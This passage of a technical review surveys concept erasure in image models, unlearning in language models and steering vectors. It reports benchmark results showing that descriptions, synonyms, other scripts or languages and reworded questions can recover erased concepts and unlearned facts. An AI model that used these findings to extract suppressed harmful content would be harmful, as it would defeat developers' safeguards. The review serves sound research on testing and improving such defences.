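
For MACE, this gives (98.6 − 5.7) / 94.3 = 98.5 percent by name and (70.5 − 23.2) / 76.8 = 61.6 percent by long description. The table shows the same correction for the three methods that clearly suppressed objects by name.

| Concepts and method | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, MACE | 98.5% | 83.9% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
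| Objects, ESD | 89.1% | 69.7% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| Objects, UCE | 81.5% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Unsafe content, MACE | 64.8% | 26.8% | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Unsafe content, ESD | 63.1% | 55.0% | 31.2% | 25.6% |
| Unsafe content, UCE | 28.9% | 3.5% | 11.7% | 15.5% |

MACE leads UCE by 17 points on object names, but UCE is slightly ahead on both kinds of description. MACE's lead on names may come partly from its choice of replacement. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, MACE replaced objects with "sky", while UCE used a broader category, such as "animal" for "cat", and a model prompted for an animal may well draw a cat. The other two methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, hardly suppressed objects even by name, so their results are little help in judging the effect of wording.

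Four English speakers each matched every object description to the right one of five options, so these descriptions are clear requests for the object in an unusual form.

The classifier's results are less certain. Wei and colleagues compared its list of objects in each picture with a human's list. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap was 0.97 for the unedited model but only 0.65 to 0.70 for the edited ones. The comparison covered every object in a picture, so it does not show how often the classifier was wrong about the erased one. Still, false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap between prompts that name the object and prompts that describe it at length. The classifier found the object in 1.4 percent of MACE's images with names and 29.5 percent with long descriptions, so false alarms would have to be about twenty times as common with descriptions.

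Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found larger losses in effectiveness even for synonyms. Their benchmark, EraseBench, uses more than ten prompts per concept, ranging from simple to elaborate. Across ten visually defined objects, the target appeared in 15.6 percent of MACE's images when the prompt named it and 37.7 percent when the prompt used a synonym or paraphrase. The unedited model's rates were 86.5 and 90.2 percent. After the same correction for the unedited model's rates, MACE prevented 82 percent of appearances for names and 58 percent for synonyms and paraphrases.

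This is well below the 84 to 87 percent for synonyms in the other two tests. The difference may be partly due to the more varied prompts and to Amara and colleagues' use of an empty prompt as the replacement concept. The best method in their test, Receler, prevented 91 percent when prompts named the concept and 78 percent when they paraphrased it. Its developers had trained it against prompts designed to bring the concept back, which Amara and colleagues suggest is a reason for its wider reach.

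### Unsafe content and celebrities

The results in the lower half of the table are the most relevant to the purpose of erasure, and they are much worse. With long descriptions, the unedited model produced the unsafe content in 39.4 percent of images and the MACE model in 34.5 percent. Even when the prompt named the content, MACE prevented only about two thirds of appearances.

Some of these prompts may be borderline, however. Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the long descriptions of unsafe content "indirect, subtle, and fully safe". Human readers matched 79 percent of the short descriptions and 89 percent of the long ones to the right category, but a reader can recognise that a text alludes to violence without agreeing that the resulting picture is harmful. The categories, which include "shocking" and "illegal activity", are also vaguer than "dog". Erasure barely changed how often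 the classifiers flagged these images, but this is weaker evidence about pictures that everyone would call harmful.

A separate test used 4,703 prompts from the Inappropriate Image Prompts collection, many of which do not mention sexual content. Lu, Wang and colleagues ran a nudity detector on the resulting images and found 743 exposed body parts with the unedited model, 315 after ESD-x, 182 after UCE, 123 after ESD-u and 111 after MACE. The count includes feet and armpits, so not every detection is explicit. ESD-u's lower count than ESD-x's fits the idea that changing layers outside cross-attention helps when the prompt does not name the concept. But ESD-u models were worse at drawing the nine other classes in the ten-class test, getting them right 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent for ESD-x models.

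In *EMMA*, MACE scores 97.6 for erasing celebrities when prompted with long descriptions, but the unedited model already scores 92.5 because it rarely draws the right person from a description of their career and features. On short descriptions, the unedited model scores 96.0. An erasure method that did nothing would therefore appear to succeed. Human readers identified the person in 93 percent of the descriptions, so the wrong images are mainly due to the model's limitations rather than unclear descriptions. The problem is smaller for art styles and logos, where the unedited model scores 80 to 89 on descriptions.

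### Subclasses, adjectives and neighbours

A model can also still draw an erased concept when the prompt names one of its subclasses. Saha and colleagues found that models with "vehicle" erased could still draw bicycles and cars, and they ran the same test on 11 broad categories. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials. Each attribute has three values or can be absent, which gives 64 prompts per object (4 × 4 × 4) and 5,056 in all, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They generated four images per prompt with each edited model.

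After a category was erased by name, its members still appeared in more than 80 percent of images for all six methods in seven of the 11 categories, according to the paper's results table. (The paper's text gives the number of categories as six in one place and eight in another.) Vehicles appeared in 95.7 percent of the unedited model's images and 91.6 to 95.4 percent of the edited models' images, so the best method prevented only about 4 percent of appearances. The effect was among the larger ones for kitchen items, which fell from 94.5 percent to between 58.9 and 66.1 percent.

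The losses above suggest why even typical vehicles such as cars survive erasure. Calibrating on the word "vehicle" changes the model's response to that word and to similar embeddings, and the embedding of "car" may not be similar enough.

Saha and colleagues measured a prompt's distance from the target by the cosine between the two text embeddings and by the number of attributes that differ. Suppression weakened with distance on both measures. All six methods stopped the model from drawing "a bird", for example, but it still drew "a red bird". Over all 64 prompts for an erased object, the object appeared in 23 to 34 percent of images, compared with 93 percent before erasure.

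Surprisingly, a few adjectives have this effect even though the prompts still contain the erased word. The text encoder computes the embedding of a word such as "car" partly from the words before it, so a string of adjectives probably moves it away from the embedding that the developer edited. In *EMMA*, attaching a single word to the name, as in "cutecat", made little difference to MACE. But 54 of the 64 prompts for each object in Saha and colleagues' test contain two or three attributes, and some describe odd things, such as a rubber car.

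The same edits also damage concepts they should have spared. Models edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. On prompts outside the erased concept, success fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, with the largest drops for the closest neighbours. In EraseBench, the share of correct images for neighbours of the ten objects, such as a tiger when the target was a cat, fell from 85.0 percent to 66.4 percent with MACE and 65.4 percent with Receler. UCE kept it at 82.7 percent but left the target in 41.8 percent of images. A developer therefore cannot simply strengthen the edit until it covers the red bird, because the stronger edit may damage neighbouring concepts first.

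Adding similar concepts to the list of those to preserve helped only partly. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the preserve list one by one, the images of those animals improved but cats gradually came back. Saha and colleagues had more success lengthening the list of concepts to erase. Erasing all 63 attribute variants of a couch or a teddy bear at once left the object visible, but erasing them one after another suppressed it better. Prototype-guided erasure and Diversified Unlearning are more systematic attempts to calibrate erasure on more than a concept's name.

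### Blocked guidance or real removal

A model may fail to draw an erased concept because it has lost the ability, or because the prompt no longer leads it to the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. If the model is only avoiding the concept, the concept should return whenever something other than the blocked prompt leads the model to it.

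They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. One test, textual inversion, searches for an artificial embedding that makes the edited model draw the concept. In another, the original model runs the first 5 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The table gives, for six of the methods, the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column gives the same percentage for unrelated concepts, which should stay high.

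| Method | Name | Textual inversion | Original model's first 5 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

All six methods appear to work when the prompt is the concept's name. The other tests distinguish UCE and the two versions of ESD, which mostly block guidance, from gradient ascent, the task-vector method and STEREO, which come closer to removing the concept. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a model to draw the concept more, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO alternates between finding prompts that bring the concept back and training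 against them.

The division between methods is not clear-cut. With STEREO, the concept appeared in 21.2 percent of images when the original model completed ten steps instead of five. The task-vector model resisted textual inversion but could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing. The three more thorough methods also damaged unrelated concepts the most, so some of their resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

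Textual inversion probably overstates what the edited models retain, because an optimised embedding can itself carry information about the concept's appearance. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues avoided this problem in a third test, which used the ordinary prompt but added extra random noise after each step so that the image could develop differently than usual. The concept appeared in 21.9 percent of UCE's images and 30.7 percent of ESD-x's, but only 2.7 percent of gradient ascent's and 1.1 percent of STEREO's. They ran the test several times per prompt and kept the image closest to the concept, so these figures show that the concept can return but overstate how often it would.

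Blocked guidance would explain why ESD and UCE let objects through in *EMMA*. On this account, the methods stop the word "dog" from leading the model to a picture of a dog, but a sentence about a playful companion with a wagging tail still can. The more thorough methods might block both prompts, but Lu, Kriplani and colleagues did not try descriptions, and Wei and colleagues did not include those methods. Removal would not guarantee that the model loses every form of a concept either. If a developer uses pictures that the model draws from the word "church" to make it less likely to draw churches, those pictures may include few wooden chapels or converted warehouses.

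### Harmful concepts and newer models

Most of this evidence concerns harmless things such as dogs, couches and golf balls, which make good test material because a classifier can recognise them and people agree about what counts. Violence and harassment are harder to identify because they depend on what is happening between the people in a picture and have no single typical appearance. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues leave abstract concepts such as violence out of their study. EraseBench includes some explicit and safety-related concepts, but its summary for them combines results on the target, its paraphrases and its neighbours into one score. Results on the unsafe categories in *EMMA* suggest that erasure works less well for harmful concepts than for objects, but those categories and prompts are vague, so it is hard to tell how much less.

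The base models are also old. Saha and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Lu, Kriplani and colleagues all edited versions of Stable Diffusion between 1.4 and 2.1, which date from 2022. Recent work still uses ESD and UCE as baselines, for instance *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). But methods do not always transfer to newer systems. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a different procedure.

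Newer models could make the problem better or worse. A model that understands long descriptions well can produce an erased concept from more kinds of prompts, and might draw the celebrities that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not identify. But if it represents "dog" and a description of a dog in much the same way, an edit to one is more likely to affect the other.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOCK, a method for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity. In these models, everything from the text encoder passes through a narrow layer before it reaches the image generator. BLOCK replaces that layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce the layer's output using separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The developer finds the features responsible for a concept and redirects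 them. On FLUX, BLOCK removed art styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods. Kumar and colleagues also found it robust to adversarial prompts.

Kumar and colleagues define a target concept by the tokens that express it, such as "Van Gogh" in "a cat in Van Gogh style". Whether BLOCK also suppresses a description of swirling night skies in thick paint depends on whether the features that respond to "Van Gogh" also respond to the description.

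## Does unlearning in a language model reach other phrasings, formats and languages?

After unlearning, a model can often still reveal a fact when asked questions unlike the ones the developer used to remove it. In tests, models that had stopped answering a question in one form still answered it in another script, in another format or from an indirect description. How far the forgetting spreads depends on the texts the developer trains the model to forget, the unlearning method and how the model learned the fact.

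### What the loss covers

The developer needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains knowledge to keep. One widely used method, gradient difference or GradDiff, trains the model to make the first improbable and the second probable. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, write its objective as minimising

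(1/N) Σᵢ log P_θ(forget textᵢ) − (λ/M) Σⱼ log P_θ(retain textⱼ)

P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives a text, N and M are the sizes of the two sets, and λ sets the balance between the sets. When the texts are questions with answers, the developer normally uses the probability of the answer given the question.

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the first term keeps rewarding the model for making the forget texts even less likely, which can ruin its other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces that term with one that levels off:

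−(2/β) log σ(β log[P₀(answer) / P_θ(answer)])

P₀ is the original model's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first, NPO pushes the answer's log-probability down as hard as GradDiff does. With β = 0.3, the push drops to 40 percent of its initial strength once the answer is 100 times less likely. SimNPO is a variant that doesn't use the original model. Another method, RMU, trains one layer so that forget texts produce activations in a random direction.

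In all four methods, the forgetting part of the loss depends only on texts in the forget set. If a question appears there only in English, nothing in the loss rewards the model for failing to answer it in Spanish. The Spanish version becomes harder to answer only if the model uses some of the same weights for both versions. With NPO, the gradient from the forgetting part also shrinks once the English answer is improbable, even if the Spanish one is still likely.

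Evidence is mixed on how well unlearning carries over to different wordings. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) concludes that unlearning mostly suppresses the sentence patterns of the forget set, and recommends rewriting the forget questions in varied syntax. But *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that RMU and NPO still worked with rewritten or incomplete forget texts, which suggests that they also act on meaning. A rewritten sentence usually keeps the original's names and key terms, however, so changing the language or script is a harder test.

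### Other languages and scripts

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script. For each of 27 languages, they trained a separate copy of three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on facts about invented authors. They then applied SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU in the same language to make the models unlearn some of the facts. For comparison, they trained matching models without the facts chosen for unlearning.

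They measured how much of the learned advantage unlearning removes:

removal = (p_learned − p_unlearned) / (p_learned − p_never)

Each p is the average probability of the correct answer. If it is 0.8 after learning, 0.2 after unlearning and 0.1 in the model that never saw the facts, removal is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 86 percent. Skow and colleagues stopped each run once removal in the training language reached 95 percent, to compare methods at similar strength.

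| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Translating only the question recovered little, but when the answer was in the other language too, RMU left more than a third of the access on average. GradDiff's 110.5 percent means its models gave the answers a lower probability than models that had never learned them did, so some of its wide reach is probably general damage. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a model that had undergone NPO in Arabic scored 0.596 in Arabic on facts it should have kept, but averaged 0.030 in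 other languages. If a model has lost nearly everything in a language, the absence of the target facts there doesn't show that the unlearning was precise.

The worst language was not always a rare one. With RMU it was Russian for 27 of 70 models and English for 10.

Unlearning a fact in one script can fail to carry over to another script of the same language. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using a Hindi question in Roman letters, with the answer in the native script. The answer's likelihood fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 for that question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked the same question in native script. Across 318 facts, unlearning in the same script as the test question lowered the answer's likelihood by an extra factor of roughly 400 with SimNPO and 4,000 with RMU.

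Forgetting also spreads less when the model learned the facts in several languages. Skow and colleagues taught other models the facts in six languages, then applied SimNPO in one of them. Averaged over the choice of language, 72 to 88 percent of the access remained in the other five. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned its facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning in English cut its English score of 97 by 93 points, but its Chinese score by only 9 and its Russian score by 4.

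*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) discusses one explanation, that languages share only some of the parameters that express a fact. A model that learned a fact only in English must use what it learned in English to answer in Russian, while one that learned it in both languages may have a separate way to recall it in each. Unlearning can also transfer more in one direction than the other. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, one method left the target facts with a score of 0.519 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.009 in Bengali after unlearning in English.

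### Choosing languages under a budget

A developer who can afford forget texts in only a few languages has to choose them well. Skow and colleagues' selection method, COVER, predicts which languages will do the most for the rest, using only harmless texts and the model's activations before unlearning. For each source language s and target language t, it computes a margin:

M(s→t) = average of [similarity of a text in s to its translation in t − its similarity to the closest other text in t]

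A large margin means that the model represents a text and its translation as nearly the same thing. The simple version of COVER gives each uncovered language the margin of its best source, and picks the set S with the highest average:

coverage(S) = average over t outside S of max_{s∈S} M(s→t)

If Nepali has a margin of 0.3 from Hindi and 0.1 from English, a set containing both languages gives it the larger margin, 0.3. Adding a third language that resembles Hindi would do little for Nepali but might leave Swahili uncovered. This may be why combining the three languages that worked best individually was not the best strategy. In one comparison, Llama models still gave complete answers to 32.4 percent of the forget questions with that combination and 25.7 percent with the one COVER chose. The figures for Aya were 29.8 and 25.6 percent, and for Qwen the two combinations gave equal results.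 A second version of COVER learns from earlier unlearning runs how to weigh several such measures.

In the main test, COVER chose three of six languages in which to unlearn new sets of facts. Its choices left 7.8 to 27.3 percent less access to the facts in the other three languages than the average choice did. In the best case, 28.5 percent of access remained, compared with 39.2 percent for the average choice. In the worst case, the figures were 44.9 and 48.7 percent. That difference was smaller than the variation between runs, and reusing the best languages from an earlier request would have worked better. The reductions were smaller on real news articles with human translations, at 6.1 percent for Aya and 2.6 percent for Qwen when prompts came from the start of an article.

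Choosing which languages to unlearn in therefore helps, but a good deal of the knowledge remains accessible. Averaged over nine models, complete answers leaked on 55 percent of questions after unlearning in English alone, 20 percent with the best three languages and 14 percent with all six. However, the share of garbled answers rose from 3 percent with English alone to 13 percent with three languages and 17 percent with six.

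### Other wordings and question formats

Skow and colleagues also reworded the English questions in two dozen ways. After unlearning with SimNPO, rewordings that changed a modal verb (a word such as "can" or "might") made the correct answer more likely than other rewordings did in 67.6 percent of comparisons. But the figure was already 77.7 percent before unlearning, so these rewordings may be better prompts for these models in general rather than evidence of a particular gap in the unlearning.

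Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether unlearning a claim carries over to different questions about it. They extracted claims from computer science, medical and retracted papers in the OLMo models' training data. GPT-5 wrote two questions about each claim in each of four formats, and the researchers split the usable questions into two sets. A model that unlearns a claim using one set should also fail the questions in the other.

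Unlearning mostly did not carry over from the first computer science set to the second. After GradDiff on the first set, OLMo's share of exactly correct answers fell from 94.2 to 58.2 percent on that set, but only from 89.2 to 88.2 percent on the second. The table breaks down OLMo's errors after unlearning.

| Question format | Errors on the set used for unlearning | Errors on the other set |
|---|---|---|
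| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% |

The model may have learned to answer "false" to true/false questions rather than forgotten the information. Paul and colleagues take its high error rates on true/false and assertion–reason questions as a sign of stronger forgetting. But after unlearning on the first set, the model got two thirds of that set's true/false questions wrong and all of those in the second set right. A model that had lost the information and was guessing would get about half wrong, and would not get every question in the other set right. In the paper's sample claim, one true/false statement is true and the other is false. If the true statements mostly went into the first set, a habit of answering "false" would produce both figures. Unlearning on the second set gave the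 reverse pattern, with 49.5 percent errors on its own true/false questions and 1.0 percent on those in the first.

The forgetting was sometimes broader. When Paul and colleagues used NPO with a retain set on Llama-3-8B and the medical claims, exact answers fell from 71.9 to 26.7 percent on the trained set and from 56.5 to 15.4 percent on the other set. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also dropped from 64.8 to 47.3 percent. The model still did well on the retain questions, so testing it on those alone would not have revealed the damage.

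### Forgetting narrowly and retaining broadly

Developers want the model to forget a few facts however someone asks about them, and to keep everything else it knows. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built SUITE, a collection of training and test data, for this purpose. It covers 25 facts on each of four topics, one of which is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and has three types of question about each fact. A direct question names the topic and asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question asks how far into its flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

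Each question also has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it. This is a strict standard, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) had already found that tests that use only one wording overestimate forgetting.

Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger facts using only direct questions. They then repeated the training with SUITE, which adds reverse questions and a more detailed retain set but reserves indirect questions for the test. The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still revealed, with each fact counting for four percentage points.

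| Method | Direct-only training: direct | Direct-only training: direct or indirect | Direct-only training: reverse | SUITE training: direct or indirect | SUITE training: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 12% | 0% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

NPO and RMU looked successful on direct questions, but reversed questions could still recover nearly every fact. Training on reversed questions fixed this for NPO. NPO also improved on indirect questions, which is better evidence of wider forgetting because the model had not trained on that type. RMU still failed on both reversed and indirect questions.

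Direct-only training also made the models forget too much. Before unlearning, Llama answered 44 percent of questions about the shuttle's other history. Afterwards it answered at most 16 percent, whichever method was used. RMU disrupted answers whenever a question contained the capitalized word "Challenger", even in a spelling puzzle, but not when it contained the lower-case "challenger". RMU had evidently tied the forgetting to the name, which also explains why it missed indirect questions that omitted it.

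Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to give a fixed refusal, such as saying it cannot verify the information, whereas GradDiff and NPO only make the old answer less likely. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On forget questions, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the refusal, and on retain questions it keeps them close to the original model's. A scaling factor keeps either part of the loss from dominating. The training also includes answers that start with part of the forbidden fact and then switch to the refusal.

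After unlearning all four topics in turn, Llama revealed 3 percent of the facts under the strict test, down from 95 percent, and its accuracy on retain questions fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 percent. Questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other unfamiliar prompts raised the share of facts revealed by no more than two points for any method. That is much better than the results of Skow and colleagues would suggest, but French and Spanish are close to English and common in training data. A learned refusal may also resemble the blocked guidance in image models, where the concept remains but the prompt no longer leads to it. As evidence against this, when Peleg and colleagues unlearned all the topics together and then trained further on retain questions, JensUn++ leaked least.

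### How the model learned the fact

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) varied how models learned facts before unlearning. They taught models facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases, and then made the models unlearn some of the facts. They tested the models with wordings used in neither learning nor unlearning. On their main measure, a score of 0.5 means that the model forgets the target facts and the other facts at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective forgetting.

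Learning from paraphrases reportedly gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons. For Gemma2-2B, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.60 with gradient ascent (GradDiff without the retain term) on the original training texts. Most gains were smaller. A likely reason is that a model trained on only one sentence can memorise it, while a model given several paraphrases is more likely to store the fact in a form shared across wordings, so suppressing one wording also affects the others.

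But facts in ordinary documents are mixed with other facts. When Wu and colleagues taught the models from short biographies and then unlearned only some facts about each person, most scores were close to 0.5. Rewriting the biographies as lists of separate sentences raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

This may explain an apparent conflict with Paul and colleagues, who found that forgetting spread between their two question sets mainly for papers with fewer citations. A much-cited claim appears in many wordings, which should help forgetting spread, but it also appears alongside many other claims in texts outside the forget set.

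### Hazardous knowledge

Models learn about weapons in pretraining from many documents, probably in several languages, so this knowledge is more like a much-cited claim than a fact about an invented author. The usual test is WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Recent methods do well on the standard questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity part from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, where chance is 25 percent, and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports accuracy close to chance.

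These scores show some reach beyond the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget texts for keywords from the correct answers. It found a match for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity ones, and many matches were coincidences. A method that brings accuracy down to chance must therefore suppress knowledge that the texts never state, either because related knowledge shares parameters or because the method damages the whole subject. English multiple-choice questions cannot show whether the suppression also covers other languages and formats.

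A few studies have varied the form of the questions used to test unlearning. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested RMU and a method called ELM by recasting the biology questions as conversations and poems, translating them, and adding irrelevant text. Liao and colleagues give an example in which a model, after unlearning with NPO, answered a biology question in English with meaningless characters but revealed the knowledge when asked in Spanish.

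Liao and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on explanations of what it should forget. For each forget text, a stronger model writes out reasoning about the knowledge to withhold, followed by a refusal. Training on these explanations is combined with a loss that lowers the probability of the original texts. They report that this resists attacks better than earlier methods, which is plausible because an explanation can describe a whole category of knowledge, while a forget text gives only one expression of it.

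## Does a steering vector built from typical examples work on atypical inputs?

A steering vector built from typical examples does not work reliably on atypical inputs, and it can also fail on ordinary ones. Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations for every input, whereas unlearning changes the model's weights. In tests with multiple-choice questions, steering made the intended behaviour more likely on average but less likely for about a third of inputs. Vectors that induce refusal can make a model refuse almost any harmful request, but they also make it refuse harmless ones.

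### Contrastive activation addition

Most of this research uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), which computes a steering vector from pairs of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates CAA with a question that tests for impatience: would you prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week?

The developer writes the question out twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one. The model processes both versions, and the developer records its activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one gives the difference for that pair. The steering vector is the average difference over n pairs:

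v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ is the answer that does not, and h is the activation. When the model later answers a new question, the program changes the activation at the same layer to

h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. For example, if v is (2, 0) and α is 1.5, an activation of (1, 3) becomes (4, 3).

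Both halves of a pair contain the same question, which cancels out much of the question's effect on the vector. Refusal vectors usually don't have this benefit because they are built from harmful requests and unrelated harmless ones, so they can reflect the shortcuts described earlier.

Averaging can still neglect atypical examples. In the earlier two-group example, subtracting the vector (3.8, 0.2) from the atypical centre at (0, 4) gives (−3.8, 3.8). The second coordinate, which made that group recognisable, keeps 95 percent of its value.

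### Measuring the effect on one input

To measure the effect of steering on a single question, researchers compare the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The model's leaning towards the behaviour on question x is

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

and the effect of steering is the change in this leaning:

Δm(x) = m_steered(x) − m(x)

Suppose the impatient answer has a logit of 2.0 and the patient one 3.0, and steering changes these to 2.8 and 2.6. The leaning (the impatient logit minus the patient one) rises from −1.0 to 0.2, so the effect is 1.2, and the odds of the impatient answer against the patient one rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the effect is negative, steering has made the behaviour less likely, and researchers call the input anti-steerable.

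Every input receives the same vector, but the later layers can respond to it differently. For a small α, the effect is roughly

Δm(x) ≈ α g(x) · v

where g(x) lists how much the leaning changes for a small change in each number of the activation.

Suppose v is (2, 0) and α is 1. For 90 typical inputs, g is (0.6, 0), so the effect on each is 1.2. For 10 atypical inputs, g is (−0.3, 0.5), so the effect on each is −0.6. The average over all 100 is 1.02. A developer who checks only the average will conclude that the vector works, although it moves every atypical input in the wrong direction. The vector (0, 2) would have an effect of 1.0 on each atypical input and no effect on the typical ones.

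### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. They applied CAA to 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits or attitudes relevant to AI safety, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They measured the model's leaning at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting line.

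For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between inputs, and some inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moved them the wrong way. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also be expected to move about half of the inputs each way, so steering gave little control over individual answers in those datasets. In some datasets, including the questions about immediate and delayed rewards, the inputs formed two clusters, one of which moved the wrong way.

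Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B. Whether that answer was "Yes" or "No" made a similar difference. These differences appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training pairs. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

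Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen, and for several behaviours the vectors generalised poorly to the new prompts. The correlations compare whole datasets, so they do not show whether a vector kept working on the same individual questions.

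The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This relationship was weak, but it is a concern for safety because developers would often use steering where a model's normal behaviour is wrong, such as when an unusual request gets past the model's training.

### What predicts reliable steering

Braun used 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat to investigate why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. He computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, and this share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst.

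One predictor of reliability was agreement among the training pairs. Braun measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way when the differences pointed in similar directions. In the datasets hardest to steer, many differences were nearly at right angles to the vector.

The other predictor was how well the vector separated the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

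d' = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

Here d' is the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, about 2 percent of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint when d' is 4, and about 31 percent when d' is 1. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with a higher d'.

Both predictors describe a whole dataset, so they can miss a small group of atypical examples. Suppose 90 percent of the differences are (1, 0) and 10 percent are (0, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the typical differences and 0.11 with the atypical ones. The average cosine is 0.91, which looks like strong agreement. A developer looking for neglected examples should therefore check the lowest cosines as well as the average.

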